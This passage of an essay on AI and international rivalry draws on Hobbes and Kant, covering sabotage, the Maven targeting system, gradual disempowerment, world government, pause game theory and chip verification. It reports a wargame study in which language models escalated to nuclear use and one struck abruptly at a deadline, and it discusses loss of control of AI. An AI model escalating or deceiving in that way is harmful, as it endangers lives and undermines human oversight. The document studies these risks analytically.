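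States may also have trouble seeing when the deadline falls. Mueller expects outsiders to find it hard to follow a rival's progress towards AGI precisely. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests this would be easier, since American security probably isn't good enough to keep China from tracking the technical work. But it notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might watch an American project closely and still not think it worth attacking. Mueller adds that China might prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use.

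It is also uncertain whether sabotage would do enough damage. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them within months. A delay of months might matter more in a close AI race than it did to Iran's nuclear programme, but the saboteur would probably have to strike repeatedly, and the victim would be better prepared each time.

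The victim of sabotage could also retaliate, but Mueller observes that a threat to retaliate in kind would not deter a state that was losing the race, because it would gladly trade its own weaker AI project for its rival's stronger one. The leader would have to threaten something worse, and the worse the threat, the harder it is to believe and the more dangerous to carry out. Threats of any sort are also weak deterrents to sabotage that nobody can trace.

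In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025), also at RAND, study three ways AGI might lead to a preventive war. They judge such a war unlikely. If one did happen, they think a state trying to keep its monopoly on AGI would be more likely to start it than a state trying to prevent a monopoly.

A state with a monopoly can have reason to attack, even though the country falling behind seems to have more to fear. If the leader expects others to catch up, its chance of winning is as high as it will ever be, and its new weapons might lead it to expect few losses. In Fearon's formula, a leader whose chance of winning would drop from 0.9 to 0.6 has more reason to attack than an evenly matched state whose chance would drop from 0.5 to 0.25. American restraint during the nuclear monopoly of the 1940s is some reassurance, although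 the United States had few bombs at the time.

Other critics prefer to lower the danger without threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and assurances, and making societies better able to absorb shocks. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to cripple and prepare to counter an enemy's new weapons, whoever wins the race. A country that can withstand a rival's success has less to lose by waiting. These measures would give governments more time even if the race did not slow down, while sabotage does so only by making an attack more likely.

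Governments that feel rushed may also spend less time deliberating. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the American government on a sudden advance towards AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left. Those who believed that the first state to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant cutting short the government's usual procedures.

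### A thousand targets in a day

On 9 January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a new strategy for military AI. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, the strategy stated that moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly. On 28 February the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

American forces used Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. Newsweek reported in "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (November 2026) that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

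What went wrong at Minab is still disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

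A rate of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, does not show how long anyone spent on each. Fifty officers working around the clock could have given each target more than an hour, while five could have given it about seven minutes. Planners may also have chosen many of the targets weeks earlier. Outdated information can also lead to deaths without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers used outdated maps to locate a different building.

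Speed can still make such mistakes more common. An officer who has the final say but only a few minutes to decide will tend to accept the system's suggestions, especially if the last hundred seemed fine. The Minab strike is consistent with this, though the public evidence does not establish it.

The case is weaker evidence on whether AI rushes governments into war, since Maven sped up target selection after two governments had already decided to fight. But it is relevant to Hobbes's qualification, because a school is the sort of place that frontier defences are supposed to protect.

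### Language models in a nuclear crisis

If officers can rely on AI to pick targets, leaders might rely on it for advice about whether to escalate. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how language models make such decisions by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers loosely based on those of the Cold War. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

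On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do, and then secretly chose its actual move at the same time as its opponent. The 30 options, described only in words, ran from complete surrender through protests and conventional attacks to full nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to imitate an accident, and only that model was told.

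At least one side threatened or prepared to use nuclear weapons in every game. Claude used battlefield nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Full nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when a simulated accident worsened an already extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing badly.

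GPT-5.2's games showed most clearly that time mattered. Without a deadline, it was so restrained that it lost to both rivals every time, and it used nuclear weapons in only one game out of six. When the game had a fixed end, it used them in all eight games and won three quarters of its matches against the other models. In one game it held back for 18 turns, and its opponent predicted that it would continue to do so. Just afterward, at the last moment, it launched a large nuclear attack, which an accident turned into full nuclear war.

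Payne's results give reason for caution about taking advice from these models under pressure, but they do not show that AI would start a nuclear war. He ran only 21 games, and the ones with deadlines also had different stories, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time from that of the story. Companies have since replaced the models he tested with stronger ones. No people played the same games for comparison, though Payne cites Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who found that language models acted more aggressively than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China.

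The rules also made defeat final. A model that was behind on the last turn could not recover later, and no real lives were at risk if it gambled. Real rulers can often accept a loss and try again in ten years. GPT-5.2 became dangerous when the game ruled out a later recovery, which is a reason to worry about any real technology that leads a ruler to believe a loss now would be permanent.

### The pause between blows

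Whether AI removes the pauses between blows on which Clausewitz relied depends on how much a state gains by striking first.

Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but who would each shoot the other in the back if they could. Suppose whichever of two states attacks first has a 70 per cent chance of winning, and war does each of them damage worth 10 per cent of the stakes. Each can then expect 60 per cent of the stakes, on average, from a surprise attack. Peace would have to give each at least as much, but no division can give both states 60 per cent. If war did each state damage worth 30 per cent of the stakes, each could expect only 40 per cent from attacking, and an even split would satisfy both.

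Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often caused wars on its own. He notes that even in July 1914, leaders who believed strongly in striking first had been at peace for years with the same weapons. AI weakens this reassurance, because if weapons changed every few months, rulers would not have years to learn that they can stay at peace with them.

AI can speed up some parts of war far more than others. It already helps armies find targets, and it could let hackers attack thousands of networks at once. It does not make a missile cross an ocean sooner, and armies still have to travel to a city to hold it. Leaders would still have about half an hour's warning of a nuclear attack, but they might not dare to use as much of that time if they came to believe that the enemy's sensors had found their submarines.

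One response would be to let machines retaliate on their own. Mueller mentions this as perhaps the ultimate way to make a threat believable. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass launch orders to its missiles if a nuclear attack killed the leadership, though it seems to have kept a few officers in the chain. Such a system can give rulers more time, because they need not launch at the first alarm to be sure of revenge, but it also removes people like Petrov, who can doubt a warning.

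Machines that react to each other can also run out of control before anyone notices. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre draws this lesson from the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when trading programs helped push American share prices down about 9 per cent within minutes. A Chicago exchange automatically stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. The exchange could impose a pause on all its traders, but no higher authority can impose one on rival armies.

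Mueller thinks the record shows that wars do not start by accident, since somebody always decides to fight. He is probably right about the past, when governments had days to apologise after an accidental shot. After the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, President Clinton apologised, crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, and the two governments negotiated for months over compensation. But two automated defence systems that each treated the other's response as an attack could do a lot of damage before a president could call the other government.

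They would still have to do more than that to end the pauses altogether. A country with nuclear submarines hidden at sea could have a thousand targets hit in a day and still take the rest of the week to decide how to respond. Most countries have no such reserve, so a fast opening attack might settle a war before their leaders had met.

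## Whether sovereigns would still need their subjects' work, 2025–2026

A state could keep every enemy out and still leave its people poor if its ruler had no use for them. Hobbes thought a king who left his subjects poor would weaken himself. In chapter 19 of *Leviathan*, he writes that a monarch's riches, power and honour "arise only from the riches, strength, and reputation of his subjects", so his private interest is the same as the public interest.

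Hobbes needs this argument because he gives subjects no right to punish a bad ruler. At the end of chapter 18, he imagines someone objecting that people must be miserable under a ruler with unlimited power. He replies that rulers gain nothing by weakening their subjects, "in whose vigour consisteth their own strength and glory". He thinks rulers tax people hard in peacetime only because people are so unwilling to pay for their own defence.

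Armed neighbours give a king more reason to care whether his subjects prosper, as Kant also argued, because he needs subjects who can pay for an army and serve in it. Without enemies, he could live very well in a poor country as long as enough food and silk reached the palace.

This argument depends on the word "only", and would fail if a king could get his riches and strength from machines. In chapter 30, Hobbes does give rulers a duty to provide by law for people who become unable to work through no fault of their own, rather than leave them to private charity. If machines left most people unable to earn a living, this duty would cover most of the population. But Hobbes's sovereign answers for it only to God, so people would depend on the sovereign's conscience once they were no longer useful to him.

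Hobbes prefers a monarch to an assembly partly because he thinks a corrupt member of an assembly may gain more from treachery or civil war than from public prosperity. If AI replaced the subjects' work, an assembly of all the citizens could become the better choice, because its own members would be among those it let starve.

### Workers, taxpayers and soldiers

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states serve people fairly well because people can vote, protest and strike, and because states cannot run without them. The second reason is easy to overlook because no state has ever been able to do without people.

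Workers have received about 60 per cent of American output for over a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may eventually do almost any mental work better and more cheaply, leaving workers no other tasks to move to. Wages would then shrink as a share of the economy, and governments would collect more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers. Machines could also replace police and soldiers, who can now refuse orders and whose families a government can't safely mistreat.

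Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first, then collapse before machines can do every task. A few years of good wages would therefore not disprove the argument. The argument also doesn't require a sudden loss of control or a plan by a ruler, because companies that kept human staff would lose business to companies that did not.

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money or can threaten their hold on power. Parents may always want human teachers, for example, but a government that no longer profits from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools.

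This could happen even if people remained useful. Suppose a dollar spent on schools eventually brings a government $1.20, and a dollar spent on data centres brings $1.10. A ruler who needs money for a war will build schools. If better AI raises the return on data centres to $3, schools still pay for themselves, but each dollar spent on them brings the ruler $1.80 less than a dollar spent on data centres. The argument would fail if AI also made educated people so much more productive that the return on schools rose as fast as the return on data centres.

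### Whether a generous state would fall behind

An obvious remedy is to tax the owners of AI and pay everyone an income. Drago and Laine fear that a state that did this would lose ground to its rivals. They draw on *Anarchy as Architect* (McInnes and colleagues, 2024), which holds that states can keep only the institutions that let them compete. For example, bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons gave power to a small elite in chariots. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and power and wealth then became more equal.

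A rough calculation shows how AI could have the opposite effect. Suppose two states begin with equal economies in which machines do all the work, and every dollar reinvested adds 50 cents to yearly output. One gives its people 40 per cent of output and reinvests the rest, so it grows by 30 per cent a year. The other gives its people 10 per cent and grows by 45 per cent. After ten years the second economy is about three times as large.

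But a state may not need to keep up. Fearon pointed out that nuclear weapons let North Korea deter a country with a far larger economy. A rich democracy whose submarines an enemy could not find might accept slower growth and remain safe. Growth would also make it cheaper to be generous to citizens. Consumers now account for about 70 per cent of spending in the American economy. If output grew tenfold, their current consumption would take only 7 per cent of it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that land and energy might not become cheap in this way, because AI systems would compete with people for them.

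They also see a political danger in redistribution as a remedy. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes needs their cooperation. If citizens come to depend on government payments instead, they could be kept fed but lose the means to insist that the payments continue.

### What oil has done to governments

States that depend mainly on oil or minerals offer a partial test. In 2022 the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, got 11.5 per cent of its revenue from taxes on companies. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75 per cent. Drago and Laine say the intelligence curse will be taking hold when other states start to get similar shares of their revenue from AI companies.

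Oil does not always lead rulers to neglect their people. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received a little over $8,000 a person each year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to nine in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think Oman's ruler spent more on his people because he had reason to fear a revolt.

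That explanation supports the idea that rulers respond to threats as well as to revenue. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would help people under an autocrat with advanced AI, because the autocrat could detect a revolt early and use armed drones against it. They add that oil runs out and still takes workers to extract, so even an oil king has some reason to educate his people.

Scholars disagree about how much oil itself is to blame. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods, some since 1800, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make governments more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when governments took over the oil industry from foreign companies and kept more of the money. If Andersen and Ross are right, who collects the income from AI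 matters as much as how large it is.

One of Drago and Laine's examples is the Democratic Republic of Congo, where most people are very poor, although the country has an estimated $24 trillion in untapped minerals and the government gets about a third of its revenue from mining. But the World Bank, which they quote, points to a long history of conflict, instability and authoritarian rule, so it is difficult to tell how much of the poverty comes from the mineral wealth.

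### What armies have done for voters

Kulveit and colleagues also rely on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European rulers had to bargain with their subjects for the money and men they needed in war. Later research supports part of this. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied twenty countries over two centuries and found that those that raised mass armies for the First World War increased their top tax rates far more than the others. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men, and to most women over 30, in 1918.

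But military service has often brought no rights, and many people have gained rights without it. Under Stalin, the Soviet Union had one of the largest armies in history but never held a free national election. Black Americans served in both world wars, yet southern states kept most of their black citizens from voting until the 1960s. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when it was at peace.

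Tilly's theory may also apply mainly to Europe. Spruyt, in *War, Trade and State Formation*, notes that states elsewhere formed much faster and under heavy outside pressure. *War, Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems* questions whether foreign rivalry made rulers demand more from their subjects, since leaders try to get as much as they can anyway. If so, Kant overstated war's role, but rulers in peacetime would still have needed productive subjects, and AI could remove that need as well.

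The end of conscription is a more recent test. Britain's last conscripts went home in 1963, and the United States stopped drafting men in 1973. Top tax rates fell steeply in both countries in the 1980s, but citizens kept the vote. This is some evidence that rights can outlast the military need that helped produce them, but both governments still relied on their people to work and pay taxes, so it is not evidence that rights could outlast all of these needs at once.

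### Whether voters could still bind their rulers

Democracies already support millions of people who neither work nor fight. Pensioners receive a large share of public spending, partly because they vote and partly because younger people expect to grow old. Norway's government also has substantial income that does not come from its citizens' work, and has saved more than $300,000 per person in a public fund. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not.

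Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might depend on AI systems to write laws and explain existing ones, until neither they nor the voters could understand what the government was doing. Norway is only partly reassuring, because its people still do the country's work and pay most of its taxes.

Whether the law would bind a ruler depends on who enforces it. Hobbes raised this problem in *Behemoth*, where a speaker says that an army can force people to obey the laws, then asks, "But what shall force the army?" An army of obedient machines would not refuse a ruler's orders, as human soldiers sometimes do. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

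Voters would therefore do best to limit their rulers' power while rulers still need their work. Norway, for example, had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil. A country could likewise act before machines do most of the work, by giving its citizens shares in AI companies and dividing command of automated forces among several institutions.

### Customers and order

Drago and Laine argue that the owners of AI would not need ordinary people to buy their products, because companies could sell to each other, to governments and to a few very rich people. An economy might produce robots, electricity and rockets for these buyers and very little for anyone else. They are right that an economy can work this way, since kings and aristocrats bought palaces and warships for centuries while most of their subjects could afford little beyond food.

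A ruler would still need public order while machines were replacing workers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. Unemployed crowds could block roads, and engineers could walk out of power stations. A government that made most people poor too early might never get the machines that would let it ignore them. This dependence would protect people only until machines could repair and guard themselves.

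### Work and output so far

None of this has happened yet on a large scale. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effects on American jobs so far are small and mixed, and that most companies use AI lightly or not at all. They did most of the analysis in June, before the latest models appeared.

They do find some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. This fits the first stage of what Drago and Laine call pyramid replacement, in which companies stop hiring junior staff before they dismiss anyone more senior. Carollo and colleagues think most of the change is probably still to come.

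Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economist, calls AI's productivity gains "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (Furman, November 2026). In July he told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that AI had perhaps added half a percentage point to growth in total since 2019. He expected productivity to rise by about 2.5 per cent a year, not the 10 per cent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Feng's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?", 2026) also quotes the economist Ilian Mihov, who sees AI mostly helping workers. He says hospitals want more radiologists because each can now read many more scans.

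These findings are good evidence that governments still depend on human work in 2026. They are weaker evidence about 2036, because wages could rise for a while before collapsing, as they do in Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model.

### Who gains from the boom

For now, rivalry over AI may even be creating work. Martin Wight thought Hobbes's "thereby" could mean that competition in armaments keeps people employed, and the rush to build data centres is a modern example. Companies competing for profit drive much of it, but governments encourage it partly because they fear falling behind. According to Furman, American spending on data centres and the equipment in them has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports projected spending of $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, a larger share of the economy than the railway or motorway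 booms took.

Americans have gained much less than these sums suggest. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate the boom's effects and found that building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent. The accompanying rise in share prices brought the total to about 0.6 per cent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. The gains are small mainly because the United States imports most of the equipment. By late 2026, data centre spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP, but imports made up about 1 percentage point of that. The model leaves out any productivity gains, so it measures the boom's effect on demand and not the effect AI may have on output later.

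Shareholders have gained the most visibly. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Meanwhile, private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 to 16.1 per cent of GDP, and spending on new factories fell by 22 per cent in a year. Furman does not blame AI for all of this, but he explains that extra demand in an economy already at full employment raises interest rates, which hurts housing and similar investment. Memory chips have also become more expensive.

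Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, rejects the charge that the boom serves only "oligarchs". He recalls Paul Krugman's 1998 prediction that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine, and cites research that found online shopping benefits consumers greatly. AI may bring similar benefits that Furman's estimate omits.

Builders and electricians gain too, since Furman assumes that only about a tenth of the construction spending goes on imports. But running a data centre takes far fewer people than building one, so this work will last only while companies keep building.

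## Whether Hobbes's reasoning then calls for a world sovereign, 2025–2026

A world sovereign could not remove every danger from AI. If rulers stopped needing their subjects' work, a single world ruler would only make the problem larger. But if rivalry between states made a fatal war or a loss of control likely, Hobbes's argument about individuals, which concludes that everyone should submit to a common power, would seem to apply to states too. Einstein and other advocates of world government drew this conclusion from the atomic bomb, though states never acted on it.

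### Starting from people instead of states

Sætra (2022) argues in *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* that for Hobbes a state is worth having only because it keeps individuals safe, and that Hobbes defended separate states because he happened to live among them. On this view, the choice between a world of states and a world government should depend only on which would bring individuals more peace. Writers who apply Hobbes to world politics usually treat each state as a large person instead and ask what it has reason to do.

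For Sætra, the subjects' interests are the ones that count. This addresses the difficulty that subjects may suffer in wars their sovereigns find tolerable, but it leaves open what subjects can do about such wars. People in the state of nature can agree with their neighbours to obey a ruler, but subjects who wanted a world government would need their own governments to create it.

Sætra also addresses Hobbes's qualification, arguing that Hobbes exaggerated the misery of individuals for effect. *Leviathan* mentions families and alliances in the state of nature, and *De Cive* calls a family a little city. Sætra cites Kinch Hoekstra, who found that lists of missing arts and sciences were a stock way of describing peoples whom Europeans thought uncivilised. If some industry survives among individuals without a ruler, its survival among states does not prove that states have left the state of nature.

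This argument makes the situations of sovereigns and individuals more alike, but the milder the state of nature is, the less reason people have to give a ruler unlimited power to escape it. Sætra thinks a short and brutal life is reason enough. But average life expectancy at birth was over seventy in 2022, so his case depends on dangers that are growing or have not yet occurred.

His examples are Russia's invasion of Ukraine and climate change, and he mentions AI only when citing other writers, so extending his argument to AI is an inference. It is a reasonable one because a single failure could kill people everywhere. But he also notes that states seem to have dealt with the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. They did so by treaty, so a danger that everyone shares does not always require a common ruler.

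Sætra also worries that a world state might be too large to be stable, and that creating one by conquest might cause the destruction it was meant to prevent. He adds that Hobbes's theory would permit a world ruler who was neither liberal nor democratic. He still wants people to look for a safe route to one, perhaps by gradually transferring power to the United Nations, but he admits this is unlikely.

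### A ruler or a judge

In *Hobbes Today* (2013), the philosopher S. A. Lloyd builds what she calls a scaffold for a Hobbesian system of international relations. Her chapter on world government and war asks whether citizens of a democracy are legitimate targets when their government does wrong. She thinks Hobbes can support the view that people are not legitimate targets if they act wrongly only on their government's orders. If so, voters are usually no more liable to attack than a dictator's subjects.

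A rule like this would help preserve Hobbes's distinction between the hostility of sovereigns and the lives of their subjects, and states could follow it without a world ruler. It would not protect civilians from an epidemic or an uncontrolled AI system.

Lloyd also has an unusual view of what a sovereign is for. In *Decriminalising Hobbes*, an interview with Richard Marshall, she describes a sovereign as fundamentally a "designated adjudicator". She argues that because each of us wants other people to take their disputes with us to a judge instead of acting on their own opinion, we must be willing to do the same. She denies that Hobbes thought force alone could keep order, because people are willing to die for their religion, honour or idea of justice.

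If Lloyd is right, a state that won an AI race would need more than the best weapons to become a stable world sovereign. It would also have to give Americans, Chinese and everyone else reasons to obey that they could accept given their own beliefs.

Aaron James, another contributor to *Hobbes Today*, argues that even unselfish parties need some public way to settle disagreements, because they will judge the same situation differently. American and Chinese officials might both sincerely want safe AI and still disagree about whether a particular model was safe. James thinks such problems call for international institutions but don't quite require a sovereign. A testing body whose verdicts both countries accepted might be enough, as long as neither had a strong reason to cheat.

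### Why leading states would refuse

States that lead in AI would give up the most by submitting to a world sovereign. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect them to resist even a deal that only kept their rivals level with them. A leading state would much rather promise to respect its rivals' sovereignty, for example by leaving their nuclear deterrents intact. Lagging states have reason to reject that offer and bargain early, because if they wait until an unforeseen weapon appears, they may be too weak to insist on anything better.

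A leading state has less reason to feel safe from a loss of control, but it could reduce that danger and still keep its army by slowing down or making a limited agreement.

As Bull noted, mankind also has no outside enemy to unite against. In 1987 President Reagan told the United Nations that the world's differences would quickly vanish if aliens threatened it. An uncontrolled AI system might not unite governments in this way, even if it seemed to be a common enemy. It might side with one government against another, and people would disagree about whether it was an enemy at all until it did obvious harm.

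### Nowhere to flee

Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* in Paris, where he had fled in 1640 because he feared what Parliament might do to him. After the book offended the exiled royal court and the French clergy, he returned to London. Under a world sovereign, he would have had no other state to flee to either time.

Advanced AI could make a world sovereign harder to escape and to remove. Kant expected a world monarchy to become despotic and then collapse, but constant surveillance might allow the despotism to last. A world ruler would also have no foreign enemies to make him value his subjects. Jaede points out that Hobbes's sovereigns have a selfish reason not to govern in ways that endanger their position. That reason would be weaker for a ruler whose AI could detect every plot.

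In chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that anyone who wants to limit a sovereign must submit to a greater power that can do it. No power would be greater than a world sovereign, so by his reasoning a constitution could not limit one. He was too pessimistic, since courts and legislatures in many democracies have restrained their rulers for generations. A world authority could likewise divide its powers, or control only the most advanced AI and leave everything else to states, but it would then not be a sovereign in Hobbes's sense.

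A single world project would at least end the race. But one mistake could then affect everybody, and no independent state would be left to resist.

Hobbes would probably reply that people exaggerate the evils of strong government. In chapter 18 he says that the worst a government can do is hardly noticeable beside the miseries of civil war. The risk of tyranny might be worth taking if an AI race were more likely than not to kill everyone, but creating a ruler whom nobody could remove would be much harder to justify if the chance were one in a hundred. The choice also depends on whether states can reduce the danger without creating a world sovereign.

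### When a pause serves self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, use game theory to argue that two rival powers might stop racing to superintelligence without anybody forcing them. Their model makes these assumptions:

- Two states each choose once, either to race or to pause.
- One of them then wins. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage.
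- If the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of its AI, which costs both states *C*. If the winner paused, there is no such risk.
- The state with more computing power and better research is likelier to win. A state that races while its rival pauses improves its chances.

The 15 per cent is a rough estimate from surveys of AI researchers. In the largest survey, with more than 2,700 participants, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale.

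Let *P* be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. Let *σ* measure how uncertain the result is for a given gap between the two, and let *B* be 0.15/*σ*, the advantage gained by racing alone. If the rival pauses, a state does best to pause as well when:

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − e<sup>−*B*</sup>)(1 − *P*) − 1

If the rival races, it still does best to pause when:

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(e<sup>*B*</sup> − 1)(1 − *P*) − 1

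For two equally capable states, *P* is one half, and the formulas give these results:

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (*σ*) | Pause if the rival pauses, when *C* is at least | Pause even if the rival races, when *C* is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, the winner takes everything. If the harm from losing control would be less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win, both states race, even though both would do better if both paused. If the harm would be more than 8.9 times that value, both pause whatever the other does. Between these figures, each does best by copying its rival, so whether they pause depends on trust. The other rows show that a pause becomes easier when winning brings a smaller advantage or when the result is less certain.

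In an unequal race, the leader may pause while the laggard races. Suppose the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice, the winner takes everything, *σ* is 0.1, and *C* is 2. The leader then does best to pause, because it will probably win anyway. But the laggard can raise its chance from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses, so it races. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion", and it suggests that a cautious leader cannot count on others to follow its example.

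The model makes a pause more attractive by assuming that one state still wins the race to superintelligence even when both pause, and that each keeps its original chance of winning. Such a pause is closer to careful development than to a moratorium. A real ban would require the leader to give up a victory it expected, so the leader might refuse even where the model predicts a pause.

The result also depends on how dangerous governments think racing is. If they put the chance of losing control at 1 per cent instead of 15, but expected the same benefit from racing, the 1.6 in the first row would rise to about 38.

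Roussel and colleagues believe concern is growing. They cite a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, though their affiliation does not affect the mathematics. The evidence on public opinion is better than the evidence on rulers' views. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

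Roussel and colleagues also expect a pause to become harder if more than two states can build superintelligence. They treat each state as one rational actor, although a president facing an election may care more about the next two years than about the country's long-term safety.

The model helps show when a sovereign is necessary. States need no common power if each would pause whatever its rivals did. If each would pause only when sure that its rivals would too, they need a way to check. Hobbes's case for a sovereign is strongest when each would race even if it knew its rivals had paused, because then only the threat of punishment could change its choice.

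### Checking a rival's chips

Training the most advanced AI takes large numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to track than ideas. Aarne and Petrie propose adding a second processor to each chip to check how the chip is used. A sealed case around both would disable the device if anyone tampered with it. The second processor could prove to outsiders, for example, that the chip had not been used in a training run above an agreed size, without revealing the model or the data.

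The United States and China would first have to trust the device. They could design it together and justify every choice to each other. Or each could supply its own checking processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed. Inspectors would also watch the factories and examine a random sample of finished devices.

If inspectors tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. That would be useful against a large secret project, which needs many chips, but not against someone who wanted to copy a finished model and might need only one compromised device. The inspectors would miss a single device 999 times out of 1,000.

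Under an agreement based on verification, states would check one another and respond to cheating by leaving the agreement or retaliating in other ways. Aarne and Petrie also describe chips that would enforce the rules directly by blocking forbidden computations. Changing the rules would require digital signatures from all or most of the participating states, so no government could lift the restrictions on its own chips alone.

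Hobbes writes in chapter 17 that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", and assumes that a person or an assembly has to hold the sword. Self-enforcing chips would give a treaty some force without a ruler. But Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable. If one state found a secret way around the enforced rules, its rivals' chips would stay locked while it raced ahead. Under a verification agreement, the rivals could start racing again as soon as they detected the cheating.

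They calculate that even a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe could be enough to hold an agreement together, and a simplified example shows why. Suppose the present balance of power is worth 1 to each side, victory 1.5 and defeat nothing, and that the first to break the agreement has a 75 per cent chance of winning. If a renewed race carries a 10 per cent risk of a catastrophe that costs *K*, breaking the agreement is worth:

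0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.1*K* ≈ 1.01 − 0.1*K*

This is less than 1 if the catastrophe is even moderately worse than defeat. But if victory were worth 3, *K* would have to exceed about 10. The agreement would therefore be least stable when a government believed superintelligence would settle everything in its favour.

The chips would have other limits. Aarne and Petrie note that a chip in a drone could hardly detect whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. States would also need to register or replace the powerful chips they already own. Rendall and colleagues warn that better methods may eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, leaving inspectors little to count. Chip controls would therefore give states time, and how much depends on how fast AI methods improve.

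Governments could also abuse their control over AI chips. If every chip needed a licence, for example, a few states could shut down everyone else's AI. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting any one of several major states issue a licence, so that a device would stop working only if all of them refused. They would also exempt personal devices and always permit a basic amount of computing. These protections would divide power among states, which is the opposite of what Hobbes recommended.

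### What states had agreed by December 2026

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (September 2026). The channel resembles the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline can stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it gives neither side power over the other.

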